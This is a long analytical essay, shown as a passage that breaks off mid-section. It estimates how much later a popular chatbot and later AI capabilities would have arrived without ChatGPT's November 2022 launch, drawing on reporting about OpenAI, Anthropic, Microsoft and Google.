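# The Pace of AI Development Had ChatGPT Not Launched in 2022

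## What the question asks and where chatbots stood in late 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a user types. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it as a free web page on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025). Over the following months, investors, cloud companies and rival developers put far more money and staff into similar products, and many accounts date the AI boom from ChatGPT's release.

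Those accounts rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one event had been different. For example, Reuters wrote in a June 2026 article, carried by Inside Retail, that without the rivalry between OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, the boom "might not have arrived so quickly". The length of any delay depends on what replaces the launch in the imagined history and on what "quickly" means. A popular chatbot could have appeared three months later without shifting any later AI system's arrival by even a week.

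### A free page on an existing kind of model

The chat page used a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write and answer questions. Hsiao and Collins (2023) described such a model as a "prediction engine" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Given a prompt, it selects one word at a time from the words likely to follow. The selection is partly random because always taking the most probable word produces dull text.

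ChatGPT's model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished its main training in early 2022, according to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" for a rebuilt training system, according to *GPT-4*, the company's announcement of its next model.

Programmers could already pay to use models of this family. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API, a paid connection through which programmers use a model in their own software. OpenAI (2020) called it a "text in, text out" interface, meaning that the customer's program sends some text and gets back a continuation. Nine months later, *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported that more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, and produced 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI then dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). People who could not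 program could use the models through a web page called the Playground. Techzine put the price at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) and noted that anyone with an OpenAI account could experiment in the Playground.

A model that has only learned to continue text is awkward to talk to. If you ask it a question, it may well reply with more questions, because web pages often list them. OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a sample of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts in all. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs.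 The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjusted the language model so that the reward model scored its answers highly.

Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method, adding conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides.

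RLHF improved the models' capabilities much less. In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI attributed that model's capabilities mainly to the first stage of training and reported that RLHF did not raise its exam results. If the same holds for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT brought the public no great leap in underlying ability, though it was free, needed no setup and worked through dialogue.

OpenAI began selling access to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model trained with full RLHF, only on the Monday of ChatGPT's launch week, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned from demonstrations and highly rated samples. Paying customers had the better-behaved model for just two days before ChatGPT's release, so the API's modest public profile up to then is weak evidence about how people would have received a polished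 assistant.

### Chatbots before and after the launch

Other companies also had working chatbots. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Google's Meena, whose replies scored 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific they were, compared with 86% for people. Google trained its next system, LaMDA, on dialogue in particular (The Next Web, 2021). It later let small groups of Americans try its newest models in an app (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022).

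Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave the public both a chatbot and the files needed to run it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta AI unveils BlenderBot 3, an advanced chatbot that learns from interactions* (2022). It also released Galactica, a model for scientific questions, but withdrew it after three days amid reports of racist and false output, as Silicon UK reported. Two former Google engineers ran Character.AI, where users talk to imitations of famous people; The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* describes its first weeks. GPT-4 came after ChatGPT's launch, and Willison (2023), a software developer, recorded its announcement the same day.

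| Date | Event | Days from ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Google researchers present Meena | | Adiwardana and colleagues |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens its API to selected customers | −902 | OpenAI |
| 18 May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA | −561 | The Next Web |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI removes the API waiting list | −377 | OpenAI |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training the model behind ChatGPT | | OpenAI |
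| Early 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude and holds it back | | Inside Retail |
| March 2022 | OpenAI researchers publish the InstructGPT paper | | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 5 August 2022 | Meta releases BlenderBot 3 | −117 | SiliconANGLE |
| 25 August 2022 | Google starts a limited release of AI Test Kitchen | −97 | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens its test version to the public | | The Spokesman-Review |
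| 15 November 2022 | Meta opens Galactica | −15 | Silicon UK |
| 28 November 2022 | OpenAI puts text-davinci-003 on sale | −2 | VentureBeat |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | +104 | Willison |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard in the US and UK | +111 | Hsiao and Collins |

Bard's 111-day interval is best read as a rough minimum, for Google only, of the wait without ChatGPT, because Google was reacting to competition. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, described Bard as an answer to Microsoft's early lead, which came from using OpenAI's models. Without that pressure, Google would probably not have moved sooner.

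GPT-4's release date depended less on ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the release. But the company used data and lessons from ChatGPT while preparing GPT-4, and without them the release might have been different or come on another date.

### Three versions of "not launched"

The smallest change to history is a *delayed launch*, in which OpenAI waits and releases a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI officials considered that plan at one point, according to four people Reuters cites in an Inside Retail article. If the public had adopted the later product just as eagerly, the delay would have been about 104 days.

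In the *rival-first* version, OpenAI ships no chatbot and another company releases the first hit. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, is one candidate because it had already trained Claude. Google, which had LaMDA, is another. The length of the wait depends on how soon either company would have released a product without ChatGPT to respond to.

The wait is longer in the *no-mass-product* version, where chatbots keep appearing but none becomes a mass product for a year or more. Language models still improve and companies still sell them to programmers, but no single product shows the general public, or a company's board, what the models can do.

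The delayed-launch and rival-first versions depend on what companies had planned and for when. Internal documents and sworn testimony can show this, but they cannot show that the public would have cared. The best guide to public interest is the reception of the chatbots already in the table, which bears mostly on how plausible the no-mass-product version is.

Statistics on money, hiring and releases are easy to misapply here. A common method, the interrupted time series, projects the trend before an event forward and compares it with what followed. The projected trend describes the no-mass-product version, in which nothing like ChatGPT arrives during the whole period. If spending in 2024 was far above that trend, the gap is a comparison with a world that had no popular chatbot by 2024. Had the same rush begun in March 2023, spending in 2024 might have been nearly as high as it actually was.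 An estimate of the launch's effect that doesn't state which version it assumes can therefore be right for one and badly wrong for another.

### Three meanings of "pace"

The simplest meaning is the date of the next popular chatbot. The *launch delay*, D, is how much later a comparably popular chatbot would have appeared without ChatGPT:

D = (date of that chatbot without ChatGPT) − (30 November 2022)

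"Comparably popular" carries much of the weight. A research demo with a few thousand visitors would not end the delay, however good its model.

Pace can also mean the flow of money and people into the field, as measured by dollars invested per quarter, researchers hired, models released per year, or capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. These are rates, so they can't be summed up as a number of months. A launch could double the flow for two years and still change the eventual technology little if much of the extra money went into marketing, higher salaries or near-copies of existing products.

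The meaning with the most at stake is the date at which AI systems reach a given ability. The *capability delay*, d, is how much later a given level of capability, L, would have been reached without ChatGPT:

d(L) = (date of reaching L without ChatGPT) − (date of reaching L in fact)

The delay differs by capability level. For GPT-4's level, it is zero, at least inside OpenAI, because GPT-4 finished training three months before ChatGPT came out. For systems from 2024 and later, it depends on how much of the computing power and research behind them came from the rush that followed ChatGPT.

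D and d need not be equal. Suppose D is six months, and that without the extra money the laboratories work at two thirds of their actual speed during that time. They complete four months' worth of work and fall two months behind. If they then work at full speed, d stays at two months. It could exceed D if the late start also lost them the excitement that brought in funds, or be negative if the actual launch pulled researchers away from basic work and into products.

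### A single event with several causes around it

Companies all over the world learned of ChatGPT within days of its launch, which left no comparable group of AI companies unexposed to the news to serve as a control, as in a drug trial. Researchers therefore have to combine methods with different weaknesses. Memos from before the launch are free of hindsight, but the plans in them may have been delayed. Testimony given years later can explain motives, though the witnesses know what happened next and sometimes have a financial stake in it. An event study measures how share prices moved around a date beyond what the general market explains. It isolates a few days well but covers only what investors believed. Long data series cover what companies did, but they mix the effects of the launch with those of everything else that happened in those years.

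OpenAI thought the timing of a launch could change how fast the field moved. Before releasing GPT-4, it asked forecasters with good track records how different release plans would affect "acceleration risk", its term for racing, falling safety standards and faster AI timelines. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would each reduce this risk. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. The forecasts are informed opinion about GPT-4, without an estimate of the size of either effect, and OpenAI called its own approach experimental.

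Four other developments moved the same figures at about the same time, and so confound the comparison.

GPT-4's influence is the hardest to separate from ChatGPT's, and it began before GPT-4's official release. Microsoft confirmed in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded* that its new Bing search engine had already run on GPT-4 in preview for up to six weeks. Some of the excitement in February 2023 was therefore about GPT-4, even if people didn't know it. Quarterly data barely separates the two launches, so a simple comparison attributes the effects of both to ChatGPT.

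Image generators had already started a smaller rush before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, was admitting 1,000 users a week in April 2022 and had more than 1.5 million by September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). By 3 November it had more than 3 million (OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). Projecting from a trend line that stops in 2021 leaves out this growth and so overstates what ChatGPT added. The image tools may also have helped bring ChatGPT about. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report from February 2023 that names the popularity of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, among the reasons OpenAI revived a chatbot it had shelved.

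New chips push in the same direction. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, brought its much faster H100 to market in late 2022, and cloud companies would have bought some even without ChatGPT. Interest rates had the opposite effect, because the US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, which made borrowing more expensive and reduced investment in technology start-ups generally. Even steady AI funding in those months would have been better than expected, so a simple before-and-after comparison can understate the launch's effect on venture capital and overstate its effect on chip purchases.

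## Records from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic on when a chatbot was coming

By November 2022, OpenAI had a working but unreleased chatbot, a fully trained GPT-4, and a plan to release chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023. Anthropic had Claude. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and owned Bing, a search engine with few users. The launch delay, D, depends on what these three companies would have done if OpenAI had not changed its plan in mid-November.

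Most of the evidence is journalism that relies on unnamed employees. There are also a few interviews with executives and court testimony from a former OpenAI director.

### From a training aid to a two-week deadline

ChatGPT began as a way to improve language models. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces it to an OpenAI team that found GPT-3 hard to steer and wanted to correct this with reinforcement learning. Conversation suited the purpose because people's replies would provide constant feedback on how well the software had done. The team started building in early 2022.

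Testers were lukewarm about the result. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told Kahn that the testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Brockman described the public release as almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football, and admitted he had doubted it would work.

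OpenAI had at least two chat projects that year. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an investigation carried by Inside Retail, that some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models. John Schulman, another founder, was working separately on a chat interface. Kahn's Fortune article describes a project that grew out of reinforcement learning but does not name the team. It was probably Schulman's, since reinforcement learning was his field.

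Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, gave the fullest early account of what happened next. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023), a post on a City University of New York blog, reprints his whole column. In mid-November an executive told OpenAI staff that they would release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which was nearly ready. They updated the unreleased chatbot, shortened its name to ChatGPT and put it online thirteen days after the decision, which was therefore made on about 17 November.

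Thirteen days was enough to release the chatbot only because it already existed. OpenAI could therefore have made the same decision in October or January and released a product within two weeks. The timing depended much more on when executives saw a reason to hurry than on engineering.

### How firm the earlier plan was

Three sources told Roose that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Four people told Reuters that officials had only considered a March 2023 release "at one point".

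Reuters published its account in June 2026, when everyone involved knew that GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and people can easily misremember a loose plan as having had the date when it was finally carried out. Roose's column appeared on 3 February 2023, almost six weeks before GPT-4, so knowledge of the release date could not have shaped his sources' memories. But his sources gave no month, and Roose wrote that GPT-4 was still due sometime that year.

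There is therefore good evidence of a plan for early 2023, but weaker evidence for March in particular. Neither account establishes whether the chatbots would have been free. This matters a lot for D, because free access was one of the main differences between ChatGPT and the models OpenAI was already selling.

Kahn's account is harder to reconcile with any plan for a chatbot. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had almost killed the ChatGPT project some months before its release, and according to Brockman, the company turned to the public after other ideas had failed. OpenAI had probably lost faith in a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 but still meant to put a chat page in front of GPT-4. Employees told Roose something similar, that some thought a chatbot on a two-year-old model would seem boring. If OpenAI had no plan to release a chatbot with GPT-4, it might not have released one for a long time without the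 November decision.

### Why OpenAI hurried

According to Roose's sources, some executives feared that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. Roose named no rival in connection with the decision, though he mentioned the failures of Meta's BlenderBot and Galactica.

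Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) identified the rival as Anthropic. OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and chief executive Sam Altman immediately ordered staff to speed up a competing product, according to the same four people. One of the four recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

The accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could have been one of Roose's unnamed rivals. Reporters had also named Anthropic before 2026. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that word of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before the launch. All of these reports depend on anonymous current or former employees, and some of the same people may have spoken to more than one reporter, so the agreement among the reports is weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests.

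Rumours about Anthropic can't have been the only consideration. Anthropic's researchers had published a paper in April 2022 on training a helpful assistant with human feedback, so anyone at OpenAI who followed the field knew that their former colleagues were building one. People at OpenAI may have begun to believe in November that a product was near. If so, they were probably wrong, because Anthropic was then holding Claude back.

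Fundraising is another possible motive. OpenAI was raising a large round of capital at the time, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect this with the release. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. Documents seen by Fortune projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million, before the cost of employees' stock options. Microsoft's investment of up to $10 billion followed in January. But no one in these accounts describes an executive proposing the chatbot to impress investors, while several people describe the fear of a rival.

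OpenAI's motive for launching ChatGPT affects what would have happened otherwise. If the trigger was one rumour about one company, a small change to history would have removed it, and OpenAI would have gone back to its GPT-4 plan. If executives were anxious about competitors in general, other news would probably have prompted a release before March. OpenAI's wish for feedback also makes an earlier release more likely, since it was a reason to release an older model first even with no rival in sight.

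### A launch that OpenAI expected to be small

OpenAI's leaders did not think they were starting a boom. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also said the response surprised her. Both were speaking after the fact and had shares to sell, and being surprised by their own success makes them look good. But behaviour inside the company supports their accounts. Some employees doubted beforehand that the project would succeed, as the column in Tony's post reported, and in December 2022 Altman asked Brockman to delete a tweet boasting of two million users.

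Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, testified that the board had learned of the chatbot from social media. The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner gave this as one example of a wider habit of keeping directors uninformed.

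Toner was a named witness testifying under oath, so her account is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, but it is only narrowly relevant to timing. It makes it unlikely that OpenAI's board had approved a schedule for ChatGPT. It doesn't establish whether Altman kept a momentous decision from the directors or thought a research demo too minor to mention. Toner also had her own dispute with Altman, since she was one of the directors who removed him in November 2023, and Musk's side was using such evidence to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

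Because nobody foresaw the demand, companies would have had little reason to protect a launch date. If OpenAI had kept to its GPT-4 plan, executives would have seen the chatbots as a convenient way to show off the model, and they might have readily postponed or restricted them if computing power ran short.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said repeatedly. News reports place an early version of Claude well before 30 November 2022, but they differ on the date.

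| Account | Year | When Anthropic had Claude | Reason for holding it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | 2024 | Finished training in summer 2022 | More safety testing, fear of a race |
| NDTV | 2026 | In 2022, before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race |
| Inside Retail | 2026 | Trained in early 2022 | Safety research |
| Singh | 2026 | Working chatbot in summer 2022 | Fear that rivals would rush |

The summer date comes from Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, an article in TIME. It describes a company of about 50 people in awe of a chatbot they had just finished training, and an anxious Amodei who chose to keep testing it in private. OpenAI released ChatGPT "some three months later", which would put the choice near the end of August. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, a profile in Open Magazine, also dates the debate to the summer. According to the profile, some employees argued on Slack that a successful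 Claude would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots.

Reuters' date of early 2022 comes from Anthropic, which wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. The two dates could both be right, because a company trains many versions of a model. Anthropic may well have had a usable assistant by spring and a much more impressive one by late summer. The April 2022 paper supports the earlier date for a chatbot of some kind, and it has the advantage of predating ChatGPT's release. The summer version matters more for D, because Amodei considered releasing that one.

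Amodei has explained the motive in much the same way over the years. He told Perrigo that withholding Claude was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", and compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Similarly, an AI company that waits loses customers to one that doesn't, even if everyone would be safer if all the companies waited.

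In February 2026 Amodei spoke about this again on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. He said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race and having too little time to build the systems safely. NDTV quoted him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months", though he said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported the same remarks, so the two articles count as one piece of testimony.

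Anthropic has an obvious interest in this story. A Wall Street Journal reporter, in an article excerpted by To Vima, wrote that Amodei had built the company's brand on being safer than its rivals, especially OpenAI, and that the founders had left OpenAI partly over power and credit. By 2026 Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't make the account false. Anthropic gave its version in March 2023, when it had much less to gain from it, and no one has produced evidence of a launch that failed for some other reason. But a 50-person company also had ordinary reasons for caution, including the cost of serving a large public and the embarrassment of a chatbot that misbehaved, so safety may have been the main reason but not the only one.

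### Did holding Claude back gain any time?

If Reuters' sources are right, word of Claude reached OpenAI anyway and prompted the launch that Anthropic had hoped to avoid. That would count against Amodei's "few months", because Anthropic would have started the race by building Claude, regardless of what it did with it afterward.

The two sides disagree partly because they make different comparisons, and both can be right. If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August 2022, the first popular chatbot would have arrived about three months earlier, so Amodei's arithmetic is fair. But if Anthropic had never built a chatbot, or if word of it had not leaked, ChatGPT might have launched 104 days later than it did, when GPT-4 came out.

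Both halves of that sum rest on questionable assumptions. The gain of three months depends on Claude catching on in August, when Anthropic was almost unknown to the public and BlenderBot had just failed to catch on. The loss of 104 days is right only if OpenAI would have kept to March without the rumour. If the public would have ignored either company's chatbot, or if OpenAI would have hurried anyway, Anthropic's conduct had almost no effect.

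Some of Anthropic's critics make a broader argument that does not depend on the leak. They told Perrigo that a company that builds frontier models (the most capable of their time) adds to dangerous competition even when it does useful safety research. The Reuters account is a concrete example of how that could happen without a public demonstration or a product, if a rival learns of what the company has built.

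### When Claude would have come out without ChatGPT

Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. That date is poor evidence of when Anthropic would have launched a chatbot if OpenAI had not done so first, because Amodei has said that Anthropic waited for another company to launch one. Anthropic no longer had a reason to hold back once the race had begun.

Anthropic gave a slightly different explanation at the time. It wrote that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. GPT-4 would also have narrowed that gap, even as a paid service for programmers, so Claude might have appeared in the spring of 2023 without ChatGPT. If OpenAI had released neither, Anthropic's stated policy was to keep waiting, and the records include no date by which it would have released Claude anyway.

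A release would not necessarily have been a hit. According to Singh, Anthropic's partners had been testing Claude for months by March 2023, among them the question-and-answer site Quora, the search engine company DuckDuckGo and the office software maker Notion. These partnerships reached people through products they already used, which brought in customers but did not make Claude a household name, though ChatGPT had already taken that place by then.

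A free chatbot was also expensive to run. Altman put the computing cost of ChatGPT at "single-digit cents" per conversation, which at its popularity probably came to millions of dollars a week. OpenAI expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data in 2022 alone. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it could have afforded a free chatbot for some months, but it would have needed a large new investor soon after. It would have been looking for one around the time that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in November. Bankman-Fried had led the April round.

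### How far Bing had got

Microsoft was the other company that might have brought a chatbot to the public in early 2023. It had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and invested $1 billion in it in 2019. According to Kahn, by January 2023 Microsoft had put OpenAI's models into a programming assistant, an image creator inside Bing and several other products. Even before ChatGPT, it had a very large motive to compete in search. Google had more than 90% of the market and Bing about 3%, and Google's search revenue was $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022.

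Microsoft announced the new Bing, with a chatbot running on GPT-4, on 7 February 2023, 69 days after ChatGPT launched. The announcement alone does not establish whether the company had planned it before November 2022. The first press report of the plan that Kahn mentioned was by The Information. It came after ChatGPT's success, and Microsoft declined to comment on it.

Microsoft later described an earlier start. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model the previous summer, which led the Bing team to explore how to use it in search. Microsoft also told reporters that month that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, under the code name Sydney and with earlier models. Microsoft made both statements after ChatGPT's launch, when it probably didn't want to look like an imitator. But they are specific, and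 the summer date fits what OpenAI has said about GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022.

So Microsoft probably had the model, the motive and some working software before 30 November, but it is much less clear how close it was to a release. "Exploring" a technology in the summer doesn't mean that a company has scheduled a product for February, and large companies often test features for years without launching them. ChatGPT's reception gave Microsoft's management a reason to move faster. It also removed much of the risk, since millions of people had already shown that they would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. Without that reception, Microsoft might still have released Bing chat in February, held it until GPT-4's official release, or kept it as a small experiment for longer.

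Bing's chatbot also might not have been popular enough to end the delay. Microsoft at first admitted people from a waiting list, and it was asking them to switch to a search engine that few used. But the new Bing had a better model than ChatGPT and the publicity of one of the world's largest companies. Its reception in February 2023 isn't conclusive evidence, because the press and the public were already excited about chatbots.

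### The delay if only OpenAI's timing changes

In the delayed-launch scenario, no rumour reaches Altman in mid-November and everything else stays the same. OpenAI releases its chatbot with GPT-4, and D is 104 days, or about three and a half months, provided the public is just as eager.

The wait could have been shorter. OpenAI still had the unreleased chatbot, and any new worry about a competitor could have led it to launch two weeks later. Microsoft might have caused that worry. If Bing had launched a chatbot on 7 February running on OpenAI's newest model, OpenAI would have had little reason to hold back its own for five more weeks, and D would have been closer to 70 days.

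The wait for a popular chatbot could also have been longer. Without the data and lessons from ChatGPT, OpenAI might have wanted more time to test GPT-4. The model was also expensive to run. When OpenAI released it, ordinary users got it through ChatGPT Plus, the $20 monthly subscription, while free users stayed on GPT-3.5. If people had never tried a free chatbot, one available only to subscribers might have drawn tens of thousands of enthusiasts instead of millions of people.

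A cautious chatbot release might have followed the pattern of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI let people in gradually from April 2022 and dropped the waiting list in late September, more than five months later. At the same pace, a GPT-4 chatbot first released in mid-March 2023 would have opened to everyone around the end of August, making D about nine months. This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the delay, since DALL·E had well over a million users before the waiting list ended.

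The best single estimate of the wait in this scenario is three to four months, with two and nine months as plausible outer values. This assumes that OpenAI would still have released its own chatbot. Without one, the remaining candidates look weaker. Claude had no release date and came from a small company, and the new Bing ran on a model that OpenAI would have had to supply. Google was better placed than either, with its own language models and the data centres to serve millions of people.

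## Records from Google and DeepMind on when a chatbot was coming

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its executives turned down several proposals to let the public use it. If no rival had launched a chatbot, Google's release date would have depended on when those executives changed their minds. Google's research papers describe fairly well what its chatbots could do, but its plans are harder to establish. The main account of them is a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, carried by Fox Business. Most of its sources are current and former employees, and only a few are named.

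### From Meena to LaMDA

Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. By January 2020 it had 2.6 billion parameters and had been trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues devised a score to test it. Crowd workers chatted with Meena about anything they liked and judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

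The full version of Meena, which had a filter and a tuned method of choosing replies, scored 79%, compared with 86% for people. Without those additions, the model scored 72%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%.

In 2020, Google was further from ChatGPT than the seven-point gap between Meena and people suggests. The score measured small talk. People scored 86%, losing most of their points for being vague, so their score was not a demanding target. The workers judged replies by common sense and didn't have to look anything up. In one chat, Meena made a good joke about a cow going to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", but that isn't evidence that the program could explain a tax form. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, suggested that such a chatbot could make computers more human-like and give people practice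 in foreign languages.

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and made it about 50 times larger, with 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that 92.3% of the chatbot's replies made sense.

Google also trained LaMDA to check its own drafts. LaMDA wrote a reply, sent queries to a search tool and rewrote the reply using the results. In one conversation, it first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who had been active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced this claim with a fact about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

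The checking helped, but not enough for a company whose main business was answering questions. Known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in an educational test, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the researchers could not trace to a source. The paper presented LaMDA as a "recipe" for later products and rated its safety and factual support well below crowd workers'. LaMDA also lacked the RLHF training that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Google had a strong model by early 2022, but it would have needed more work to become as useful an assistant as ChatGPT.

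### What the team proposed and Google refused

De Freitas and his colleagues wanted people outside Google to try the chatbot from the start. The table lists the known occasions when Google considered wider access.

| Date | Proposal or decision | Outcome | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Limited release of Meena | Leadership refused | Gaurav Nemade, former product manager |
| From 2020 | LaMDA inside Google Assistant | Experiments, but no public demo | Unnamed people |
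| May 2021 | LaMDA at Google's annual conference | Two prerecorded conversations | Google and unnamed people |
| Late 2021 | A promise of release, to keep two researchers | Google made no promise and both left | Unnamed people |
| May 2022 | A public version of LaMDA | Google dropped the idea | Blake Lemoine |
| August 2022 | AI Test Kitchen | Guided demos for small groups | Google |

The 2020 refusal has the best source, Nemade, who worked on the chatbot until that year and spoke under his own name. The team had asked for a modest release, like OpenAI's early release of GPT-2 to researchers, and leadership replied that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. WERSM's *Google Built A Chatbot That Can Chat About Almost Anything*, an article about Meena's announcement, also reported that Google would not offer an outside demo for the time being. A Google spokesman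 later confirmed that reviewers had blocked wider releases over the years "for various reasons", in the article's paraphrase.

Adding LaMDA to Google Assistant would have been a much bigger step, since more than 500 million people used the Assistant every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team tested LaMDA on users' questions, but at the 2021 conference the public saw only two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Staff had prepared them a few days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. This suggests that LaMDA's public debut was not part of a careful product plan.

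De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 because they could not get the chatbot released, and they founded the company behind Character.AI that November. Pichai had personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he would not promise a launch, according to people familiar with the matter. In a January 2023 interview, Shazeer said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Pichai's refusal is the best evidence among these episodes of when Google would have launched, because he knew he might lose two of his best researchers on the subject, and a credible plan to launch within a year would have been an obvious thing to offer them.

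The claim about May 2022 is weaker. Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Journal that the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at that month's conference, but decided against it after his belief that the chatbot was sentient caused controversy inside Google. No other witness supports this. Google had fired Lemoine for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, and his account gives him a central part in the decision. Still, the account is not implausible, because Google announced a LaMDA app, the AI Test Kitchen, at that conference, and Lemoine may have been describing a debate over how open the app should be. If he was right, Google came close to a public release six months before ChatGPT and dropped the plan because of a controversy over one employee's belief.

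### A demo about dogs

Google announced the Test Kitchen in May 2022 but let nobody in until 25 August. It then admitted small groups of Android users in the United States from a waiting list, with an iPhone version to follow, as Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen* (2022) reported.

Those who got in could use LaMDA only through three guided demos, which Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described. In "Imagine It", a user named a place and explored it through suggested paths. "List It" broke a goal into smaller tasks, and "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" was a conversation about dogs. None of them would have let users ask for an essay or paste in broken code.

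Google was slowly widening access to its Test Kitchen app. In October 2022 it invited New Zealanders to register, telling them that "These aren't finished products" (Google, 2022). Without ChatGPT, the app would probably have added countries and demos during 2023. But each new demo gave people only one more narrow task, so the app could have reached many thousands of users without showing them a general assistant.

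### Which reasons would have faded

Google's managers had at least four reasons for caution, and ChatGPT's launch did not affect them equally.

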